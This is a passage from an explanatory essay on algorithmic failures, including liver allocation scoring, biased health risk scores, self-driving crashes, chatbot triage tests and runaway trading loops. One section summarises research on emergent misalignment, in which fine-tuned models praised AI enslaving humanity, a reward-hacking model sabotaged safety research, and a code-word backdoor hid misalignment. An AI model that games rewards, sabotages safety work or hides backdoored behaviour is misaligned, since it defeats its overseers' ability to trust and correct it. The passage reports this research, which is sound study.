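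Whether this counts as a failure depends on the scheme's purpose. NHS Blood and Transplant gave it two aims, to gain more years of life and to have fewer people die waiting. The ranking is defensible if only the second aim matters, since it sends livers to those who would die soonest. But judged by the first aim, the score omits most of what it was meant to measure.

### Cancer that seemed to prolong life

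The score also contained a more obvious error. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to The Lancet by Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), reports that adding liver cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease lowered their chance of being offered a transplant. According to the model, a small tumour or several tumours roughly doubled a patient's survival without a transplant, and a large tumour multiplied it by about 1.5.

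In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as other patients to leave the list because they had died or become too ill (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

The program treated cancer as good for patients, though no one had designed it to. The statisticians had fitted one waiting-list model to patients with cancer and another to everyone else. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the two populations differed in ways the models did not capture. Patients with cancer often join the list because of the tumour while their livers still work fairly well. In the data behind the score, their median bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, was 21 micromoles per litre, against 57 in the others. Each model's coefficients could look sensible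 on their own, because the absurd result appeared only when the two models' predictions for the same patient were compared.

The statisticians' choice of baseline year made matters worse. Each model adjusts a baseline survival curve up or down for the individual patient, and the height of that curve depended heavily on the year of registration used. The companion paper on results, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme* (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2021), reports simulations of a year's allocation with different baselines and data. In the first ten simulations, patients with cancer, who made up 21% of the waiting list, ranked first for between 2% and 24% of donors.

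The total number of patients who died or became too ill varied little, from 42 to 52 out of 1,194. Anyone monitoring only that total could have chosen a version that almost shut out patients with cancer without noticing the error. The scheme's monitoring committee could see it because they counted offers by diagnosis.

After the committee raised its concern, a working group started in November 2019, but the corrected score came into use only in October 2022. By contrast, when an untested software change disrupted the liver scheme in September 2019, during NHS Blood and Transplant's update of its kidney and pancreas schemes, staff removed it after eight days. Correcting the score took longer because it meant agreeing on new data, new curves and a new balance between groups of patients, whereas the software change could simply be reversed.

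### The case for the score

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) compared national records from before and after the change. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and patients lived longer after joining it. Survival after transplant did not get worse. The 2024 age study also acknowledges that death rates evened out across age groups once the scheme began, so older patients had previously been worse off.

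NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the score and national sharing together, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that much of the gain came from sharing, which let livers reach very sick patients in regions that had been short of them, or from a better estimate of need, in which case ranking by benefit might have added little.

Later figures, from the ninety-month review of October 2025, are less striking. The share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list ranged from 6% to 12% in the years since 2018, compared with 10% to 11% before. Survival at 90 days and at one year after transplant did not change significantly.

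None of these measures capture the loss that the patient groups describe. A 30-year-old who gets a liver two years late and survives counts as a success, even if the wait ended their career. One patient, who had a transplant at 27, told the charities about making a suicide plan after a couple of years on the list. The defenders can therefore be right about deaths even if the critics are right that patients lose years of their lives to waiting.

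### Revisions and the position in 2026

The 2022 update used more recent patients, dropped statistically insignificant variables, and replaced the unreliable baseline curves with curves from published research. In the simulations, it raised the number of transplants for patients with cancer from the 66 that took place to 82. Transplants for people aged 17 to 49 fell from 156 to 131, partly because patients with cancer tend to be older. The working group knowingly accepted this drop as a consequence of treating patients with cancer more fairly.

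The update left deaths almost unchanged compared with a simulation of the old score, at 48 instead of 49, and lowered the expected years of life across the whole group by about 5%. Because the number of livers is fixed, giving more to one group leaves fewer for another, and fixing errors in the algorithm does not remove the need to choose between them. In May 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant also set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the non-cancer models.

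A formal review followed. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's September 2025 response to a draft, the review's main recommendations are a score based on need, with measures that could include quality of life; no unadjusted use of age; a tool that lets people calculate their own priority; and a way to appeal. The charity, which represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often starts in young adulthood, welcomed most of this but complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

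Removing age would narrow the gap between patients with the same blood results, but a five-year target would still not count any year a young patient gains after the fifth. A score that measures only need would avoid this problem because it would no longer be presented as a count of years gained.

In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 letter, and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's public page on the scheme, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the way to match livers to patients, so the redesign had apparently not yet replaced it.

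### Health cost as a stand-in for need

An algorithm used in American hospitals shows the same kind of error with a different proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines its risk score, which hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. At the hospital studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered patients with somewhat lower scores.

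The researchers compared the scores of about 6,100 Black and 43,500 white patients with their medical records. At the threshold for automatic entry to the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input.

The bias came from the program's target, which was each patient's cost in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients cost around $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, in part because they had less access to care, so predicted spending understated how sick they were.

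Obermeyer and colleagues then trained their own models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14% of those with the top 3% of scores when the target was cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. They also worked with the manufacturer, which had confirmed the bias in a national set of 3.7 million patients. A target that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

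So changing the target removed most of the bias without any new information about patients. The liver score is harder to fix, because the American data already included records of illness, while nobody has 20 years of outcomes from today's transplants. The American study is also less direct evidence about deaths, because it measured who qualified for help and did not follow patients to see how many became sicker or died for lack of it.

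### Behaviour that nobody specified

In the boat race, the liver scheme and the American hospitals, a person could find the mistake by reading the objective. Since 2025, experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have produced harmful behaviour that appears in neither the objective nor the training examples.

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the first of them in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for computer code with code that contained security holes and no warning. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended dangerous acts, for instance, or stated that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave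 no such answers.

Two controls narrowed down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so training on code was not enough to cause the change. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but the user in each example asked for it for a computer security class. That model did not change in this way either. Since the code was identical, the difference must lie in what the examples imply about the assistant. Training plausibly strengthened the general character of an assistant willing to harm its users, because that character fits the original examples well.

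In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning smaller, openly available models separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. 99% of answers were coherent, compared with 67% for an earlier open model trained on insecure code. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

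The same group tried to train a model to give bad advice only on medicine. They succeeded only when they added a penalty for any change in its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned a general fault that affected other subjects too, which was easier to learn than one limited to medicine.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal pattern of activity linked to this misalignment. They called it a "toxic persona" and could make a model more or less misaligned by strengthening or weakening it. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour. When they mixed correct and incorrect advice in the training examples, misalignment appeared only once between a quarter and three quarters of them were wrong, depending on the subject.

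These researchers all chose harmful examples on purpose. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks like those Anthropic uses in practice. The model learned to cheat for reward, much as the boat had learned to circle. It also began to misbehave in other situations, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research in 12% of runs. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This agrees with the result for the computer-security class.

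None of these experiments tested a medical system in use. The 40% rate came from questions chosen to expose bad character, so it can't be used to estimate how often a hospital's model would mislead a patient. A company that trains on mostly sound advice would also use a smaller proportion of bad advice than those at which Wang and colleagues saw the effect. Scores like the one for livers are not at risk of this effect, because a regression on 28 variables has no general character to change.

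Where hospitals do use language models, ordinary medical errors are probably a greater danger than dramatic answers, which staff would notice and discard. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) reports that replacing 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation made it more likely to give harmful advice, yet it did as well as a clean model on the standard medical tests.

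Broad misalignment can also be hidden. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on code that had security holes only when the request contained a particular code word. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when a question contained the word, and almost never otherwise. A hospital that tested this model without knowing the word would have found nothing wrong.

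## Confident mistakes on unfamiliar cases

In July 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video of his car's display, which kept showing yellow traffic lights on an open road. The car had misidentified the moon, which was low and yellow, as a traffic light. The owner complained that the driver assistance also kept trying to slow the car down.

Nobody was harmed. The driver could see the wrong label on the screen, the error made the car more cautious, and he could press the accelerator. If a lorry had been close behind, a sudden slowdown for the moon could have been dangerous.

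Unlike the liver score, this system had a sensible goal. It presumably failed because a yellow moon near the horizon looks more like a traffic light than anything else the software has a label for.

### Why the model shows no doubt

A program that labels images calculates a score for each label it knows, and a standard formula turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. These percentages compare the known labels with each other, but don't measure how closely the image resembles anything in the training data. If the only labels are car, street lamp and traffic light, the program can give an image of the moon a score of 95% for traffic light.

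A toy example with invented numbers shows how extreme this can get. Suppose a model tells traffic lights from street lamps by a single measurement, x, and calculates the probability of a traffic light as

1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

The model's training examples all had values of x between 3 and 7. The formula gives 50% at x = 5 and 98% at x = 7. At x = 20, far outside the training data, it gives more than 99.99%, so the model is most confident where it has no evidence. Models with thousands of inputs behave less simply, but ordinary training only rewards correct labels on the examples supplied, so it doesn't teach a model to be less confident elsewhere.

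*Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of cases a model was trained on and the mix it is used on. It can come from a new place, a new season, a change in how people record data, or a rare event. In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, Santoro (2026) warns that errors outside the training conditions can be systematic as well as hard to anticipate.

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Because calibration is an average, a model can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident on a small group of cases. Suppose a hospital's model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence. It is right on 896 of 990 ordinary cases and 4 of 10 unusual ones, so 900 answers are correct, which matches its stated confidence. If another hospital uses the model and half its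 patients are unusual, only about 65% of the answers will be correct, but the model's stated confidence will still be 90%.

People can also be badly calibrated. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term *calibration debt* for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Many satisfactory results widen the gap, and severe failures may be too rare to close it. The paper offers a framework and no new measurements, but a 2018 crash in Arizona fits the framework well.

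### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise. Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs.

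| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
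| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Without them, it predicted that Herzberg would stand still. Once a label had lasted a moment, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Both predictions placed her outside the car's path, although she was walking steadily towards its lane.

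A much simpler program that ignored the labels and extended a line through her last few positions would probably have predicted the collision. The changing labels also indicated that the classification was uncertain, but the car was not designed to slow down in response. It did slow slightly before the crash, but for a right turn it had already planned.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake hard for no reason. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

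After the second had passed, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of the lost second's effect. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, and stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 8.4 m/s². This exceeded Uber's limit, but police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph.

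Removing the suppression alone would have achieved much less, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. Under that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. The best chance of saving her had passed before the suppression began, because the software had spent more than four seconds predicting the wrong path.

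Two other protections were missing. Volvo's emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system drove, because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations, and the car hit the pedestrian at under 10 mph in the other three. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time.

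### What the press got wrong

Investigators found that street lamps lit the road well enough to see the woman with the bike. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the operator took control herself by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The Guardian essay, published before the investigation ended, said that the road was poorly lit and that the computer clearly identified the woman at the last second, then "abruptly handed control back". It also suggested that nobody might ever know whether poor programming was to blame. Some of the wrong labels remain unexplained, but the rules that discarded the woman's movements and delayed the brakes were ordinary design choices that engineers could read and change.

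Later accounts had the final findings but simplified them. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, wrote that the car did not stop because Uber had not programmed it to react to jaywalkers, and listed "pedestrian" among the changing labels. The design did lack a jaywalking goal for pedestrians, but it could still have predicted a crossing from Herzberg's speed and direction if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. The broadcaster KPBS (2019) wrote that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. It could brake to avoid one, but only after the one-second delay and within Uber's limits.

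After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the suppression and left Volvo's emergency braking on. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the crash data through the new software, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms. This is weak evidence that the original fear of false alarms was groundless, because Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

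### The safe manoeuvre that dragged a woman

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fortune (2024) reports that the Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then pulled over with her pinned between its wheels, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that the car's software had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found after the impact: the software did not detect where the woman was, it was wrong about which part of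 the car had hit her, and it was wrong about the car's own position. It classified the event as a side impact and directed the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor knock from the side, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash. If a person is under the car, the only safe response is to stay still. Choosing between the two therefore depends on the same perception system that may just have failed. A cautious rule could have used the car's existing tracking data. If the software tracks a pedestrian up to the moment of contact and then loses her, the car should stay still because she may be underneath it.

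Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It acknowledged in its recall notice, quoted by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, that the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path.

Most of what the public knows about the crash comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. Even the independent analysis by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) relies mainly on the investigation's two parts, a technical study by Exponent and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report omits General Motors' internal discussions. These limits matter more for establishing who knew what than for the technical account. The technical account agrees with the recall notice, although the notice was also Cruise's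 own description.

### How sure a car should be before it brakes

Both crashes involved a choice between two possible mistakes. A car that brakes for nothing makes a false alarm, and a car that does not brake for a real pedestrian makes a miss. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and let C stand for the cost of each mistake. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), since it is a mistake only if there is no danger. Not braking has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Braking is the cheaper choice when

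p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If failing to brake for a real danger is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability of danger is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should brake even if the danger is 99.8% likely to be imaginary. The threshold would be 50% if the two mistakes were equally bad, so a program that acts only on its most likely interpretation treats a needless stop as being as bad as a death.

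Uber had reason to fear false alarms, because a sudden stop can cause a crash. Before Tempe, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit them from behind. The records do not show how many, if any, followed needless braking. Even if this risk made a false alarm 20 times as harmful, so that the ratio was 1 to 50, the threshold would still be only about 2%. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had placed a bicycle in the car's path, which surely justified an estimate above 2%.

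Uber's software suppressed its response only when avoiding a collision already required extreme braking or steering, which is when there was least time to spare. The best defence of this delay is that waiting provides better evidence, but that helps only if there is still time to use it. In Tempe, the delay left 0.2 seconds. The software's refusal to brake when braking could only soften an impact was even less justified, because the alert came too late for the operator to take over.

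A low threshold causes many needless emergency stops. At a probability of exactly 0.1%, a car would make about 1,000 for every necessary one. Designers can avoid many of these by having the car slow gently and early. Gentle braking is far less disruptive than a hard stop, so it is worth doing at a lower probability, provided it is enough to prevent the crash. When the software kept changing Herzberg's label, it still had several seconds to brake gently.

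The same rule favours staying still in the Cruise case. Blocking a lane does little harm compared with dragging a person, and the software had just tracked a pedestrian into the car's path, so the probability that someone was under the car could not reasonably have been below 0.1%. However, the rule cannot help if the collision detector passes on only a label such as "side impact" instead of a probability. The rule also needs low probabilities to be well calibrated. Telling a real risk of 0.05% from one of 0.5% takes thousands of comparable cases, which nobody has for unfamiliar situations.

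### Pneumonia and sepsis

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

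The rule was correct for the records, so testing it on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But following it would have been dangerous, because doctors would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive. Using the model would itself have caused the distribution shift.

No patient was harmed, because the researchers decided against using their most accurate model, a neural network trained on the same data. They could not tell what other rules of this kind it might contain. By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had developed a type of model that shows the effect of each factor as a graph, so that doctors can find and correct harmful effects. It was nearly as accurate as the best opaque models, and free software for building such models is now available. This approach works for a table of patient records, but no comparable method lets doctors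 inspect everything a large language model has learned.

The health software company Epic sold a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Santoro recounts that a 2021 study at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, found that the model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases and produced more false alerts than staff could manage. Changing the alert threshold would have reduced one problem but worsened the other.

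Santoro blames incomplete and inconsistently coded records, and argues that a clinician using the same records would have had the same trouble. This is his reading of the study, and a clinician can also look at the patient. His distinction between bad data and a bad model is hard to apply here, because it is a distribution shift if one hospital records vital signs later or in different fields than the hospitals where the model was trained.

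The 2021 figures are for the old version of Epic's sepsis model. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training addresses differences between hospitals, but each hospital must still check that the new version detects sepsis before its doctors do.

### Testing chatbots on emergencies

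A chatbot that tells people how soon to see a doctor is also triaging them, usually with no nurse to catch a mistake. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for this kind of guidance, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 30 medical scenarios in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote each scenario with and without measurements such as blood results, making 60 case descriptions. They varied the patient's race, sex and access to care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers.

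The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of care: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended a doctor, though never the emergency department, in 83 of 128 answers about people who could safely stay at home.

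Most of the errors behind the 52% figure came from one illness. All 64 emergency answers concerned either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people short of insulin. The chatbot underestimated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. It made no such error in a separate set of 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing, though two illnesses are too few to establish this.

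The chatbot also made errors by misjudging information it had. In one asthma answer, it noted that rising carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor breathing, then reasoned that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure. Requiring proof is the wrong standard when missing an emergency does far more harm than a needless visit. In borderline cases where the doctors accepted either of the two most urgent levels, the chatbot chose the less urgent one 73% of the time. Although the study counted those choices as acceptable, and sending every doubtful case to hospital would fill emergency departments, the answers show a similar tendency towards less urgent care.

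In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the 52% came from the test itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues had made the chatbot pick a letter, forbidden it to ask questions, and told it to use only the information in the message. To test the effect of forcing a letter, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five other models an asthma case of their own, 25 times with a letter answer and 25 times with a free-text answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of its letter answers but in all of its free-text answers. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 letter answers and all 25 free-text answers. Two Claude models correctly recommended it every time in both formats.

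The second experiment ran the original 60 case descriptions through six models. On the four emergency descriptions, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers with the original instructions. When they received the same facts in a patient's own words, they made this error in 50% of free-text answers and 21% of answers where they had to choose a letter. Free text had removed the error in the first experiment, but it made the score worse in this one.

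The scoring was part of the reason. Every free-text answer counted as an error had recommended same-day care, which falls between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now" but was scored as the former. Many answers also told the patient to check or report something before deciding. A real user could reply, but the test ended after one message.

This is a strong objection to treating 52% as a rate for chatbots in general. It is a weaker defence of ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because it was unavailable in their region. With the original instructions, the models they did test made eight errors, all on the version of the asthma case without measurements. The two teams disagree about how often chatbots underestimate emergencies, but both found errors on the asthma case.

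Newer models still have this problem. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on respiratory questions, with 50 answers from each about high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of these answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. With so few answers, the true rate behind the 8% could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, even if every answer were independent.

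Human triage also goes wrong. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses assigned the same urgency as physicians to 53% of about 1,500 children, compared with 76% for ChatGPT 4o and 47% for Grok 3, both now old models. The study treated the physicians' judgement as correct, so it measured agreement with them and not what happened to the children. Still, it shows that we cannot tell from a chatbot's error rate alone whether patients would be safer without it.

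A hospital might accept a fairly high error rate if a chatbot flagged its doubtful answers, because staff could review those first. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested this indirectly by asking the chatbots to rate their confidence as they triaged 112 written psychiatric cases. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of the 1,665 available ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies they underestimated. A hospital that sent only the less confident answers to a human would have reviewed about 70 answers and caught none of the 23 errors.

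## Runaway loops between interacting systems

In 2011 a member of a biology laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, went to buy another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on how flies develop. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen, the head of the laboratory, describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he followed the prices of the two new copies and worked out the rules behind them.

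Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Slightly undercutting a rival makes sense for a seller that has the book in stock. The higher multiplier also makes sense if, as Eisen suspected, bordeebook did not own the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order. But together the two rules multiplied both prices by about 1.268 each day. Bordeebook's price reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath dropped its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

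At this rate a price doubles about every three days. If bordeebook's price started near $135, it took about 51 daily rounds to reach the peak, so the sellers apparently left the listing unchecked for seven weeks. This did them little harm because nobody had to buy the book, used copies were available at a normal price, the listed price was obviously absurd, and one seller could end the spiral by typing in a new price.

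### Growth and delay

The two programs formed a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output returns, directly or through others, as its input. The simplest loop follows the rule

x(t+1) = g × x(t)

Here x(t) is the quantity after t rounds of the loop, and g, the *gain*, is the factor by which each round multiplies it. After t rounds the quantity is g^t times its starting value. It grows without limit if g is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if g is between 0 and 1. For the booksellers, g was the product of the two multipliers. If bordeebook had added only 0.1%, the gain would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have fallen slowly. Testing either program alone could not have shown whether the prices would rise or fall.

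Many loops are meant to correct an error, but delay can make them unstable. Suppose a program sends ambulances away from a crowded hospital. Each hour it diverts as many patients as the hospital has above its normal load, and when the hospital is below that load, it sends enough extra patients to make up the shortfall. With current figures, an excess of ten patients disappears within an hour. If the figures are an hour old, the program keeps diverting patients after the excess has gone, and the hourly excess repeats the cycle 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 indefinitely.

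A cautious manager might set the program to divert 20% more patients than the excess. This does no harm if the figures are current, because the small overshoot fades within a few hours. But if the figures are an hour old, the swings grow, from 10 patients too many to 14 too few, then 19 too many, then 26 too few. In this model, a program with current data can correct by up to twice the excess and still settle. The limit falls to the excess itself when the data is an hour old, and to about 62% of it when the data is two hours old.

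A delay in an amplifying loop is useful because it gives people time to notice the problem. Chiodo and Müller (2025) calculate in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* that if the booksellers' programs had repriced ten times a second instead of once a day, a $20 book would have passed $2 million in under five seconds.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, written by the US securities regulator (the SEC) and the futures regulator (the CFTC).

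At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling about $4.1 billion worth of E-mini contracts, 75,000 in all. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. A program set the pace of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule usually makes sense because heavy trading tends to mean there are many buyers, but much of that afternoon's trading came from high-speed firms that bought contracts and resold them to each other within moments. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, about 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

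A simple model shows how the program's selling could lead it to sell more. Suppose each contract it sells leads to k contracts of trading in the next minute, as firms pass it on. The program then sells 0.09 × k more contracts, so the gain is 0.09k. Selling grows without limit only if the gain exceeds 1, which requires each contract to change hands more than about 11 times. At five times, the gain is 0.45 and the selling settles at 1/(1 − 0.45), or 1.8 times its original rate. In the 14 seconds that FOW describes, contracts may well have changed hands more than 11 times, but the program measured volume over a full minute, so it had little time to respond to that burst. The volume rule probably made the fall worse but was not enough to cause it alone.

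Stop-loss orders created another loop. Many investors had placed these orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level and so push it down further. By 2:45:28, buyers' standing orders in the E-mini covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change and withdraw orders during the pause, but no order could be executed. When trading resumed, prices stabilised, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini had nearly returned to its earlier price. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return.

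In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They found that the relationship between price changes and the high-speed firms' buying and selling stayed the same when prices collapsed. The high-speed firms and the traditional market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far fewer than the 75,000 that one order was meant to sell. So there is no sign that the high-speed programs malfunctioned. They traded as they had on the previous three days, but this was no longer enough to absorb the selling.

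People still disagree about the trigger. Drum (2010) quotes a newspaper summary of the official report, which blamed one firm's aggressive hedging and found no manipulation. During the investigation, regulators had drawn attention to a firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m., according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Chiodo and Müller partly blame a trader who placed large orders he meant to cancel, and whom American prosecutors charged only in 2015. These accounts are compatible, because a market with so few buyers left could have crashed for several reasons. Drum drew the more worrying conclusion that regulators can police manipulation but can hardly forbid large sales.

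The programs could trade directly, and they traded too fast for people to step in. The damage was limited because most of it could be reversed. More than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% away from the price a few minutes earlier, but the exchanges later cancelled trades of this kind. A five-second trading halt also does no harm in itself, and regulators soon extended the idea to single shares with the circuit breakers described in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The Guardian essay reports that by 2014 a market-data specialist in Chicago was seeing "mini flash crashes" every week, though he could not prove what caused them.

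### Programs that missed the signal to stop

A loop can also do harm when its feedback fails. Many programs repeat an action until they receive a signal that it has worked, so they continue indefinitely if the signal never arrives. This happened at Knight Capital, the trading firm whose loss Srivastava and Sah used as their example.

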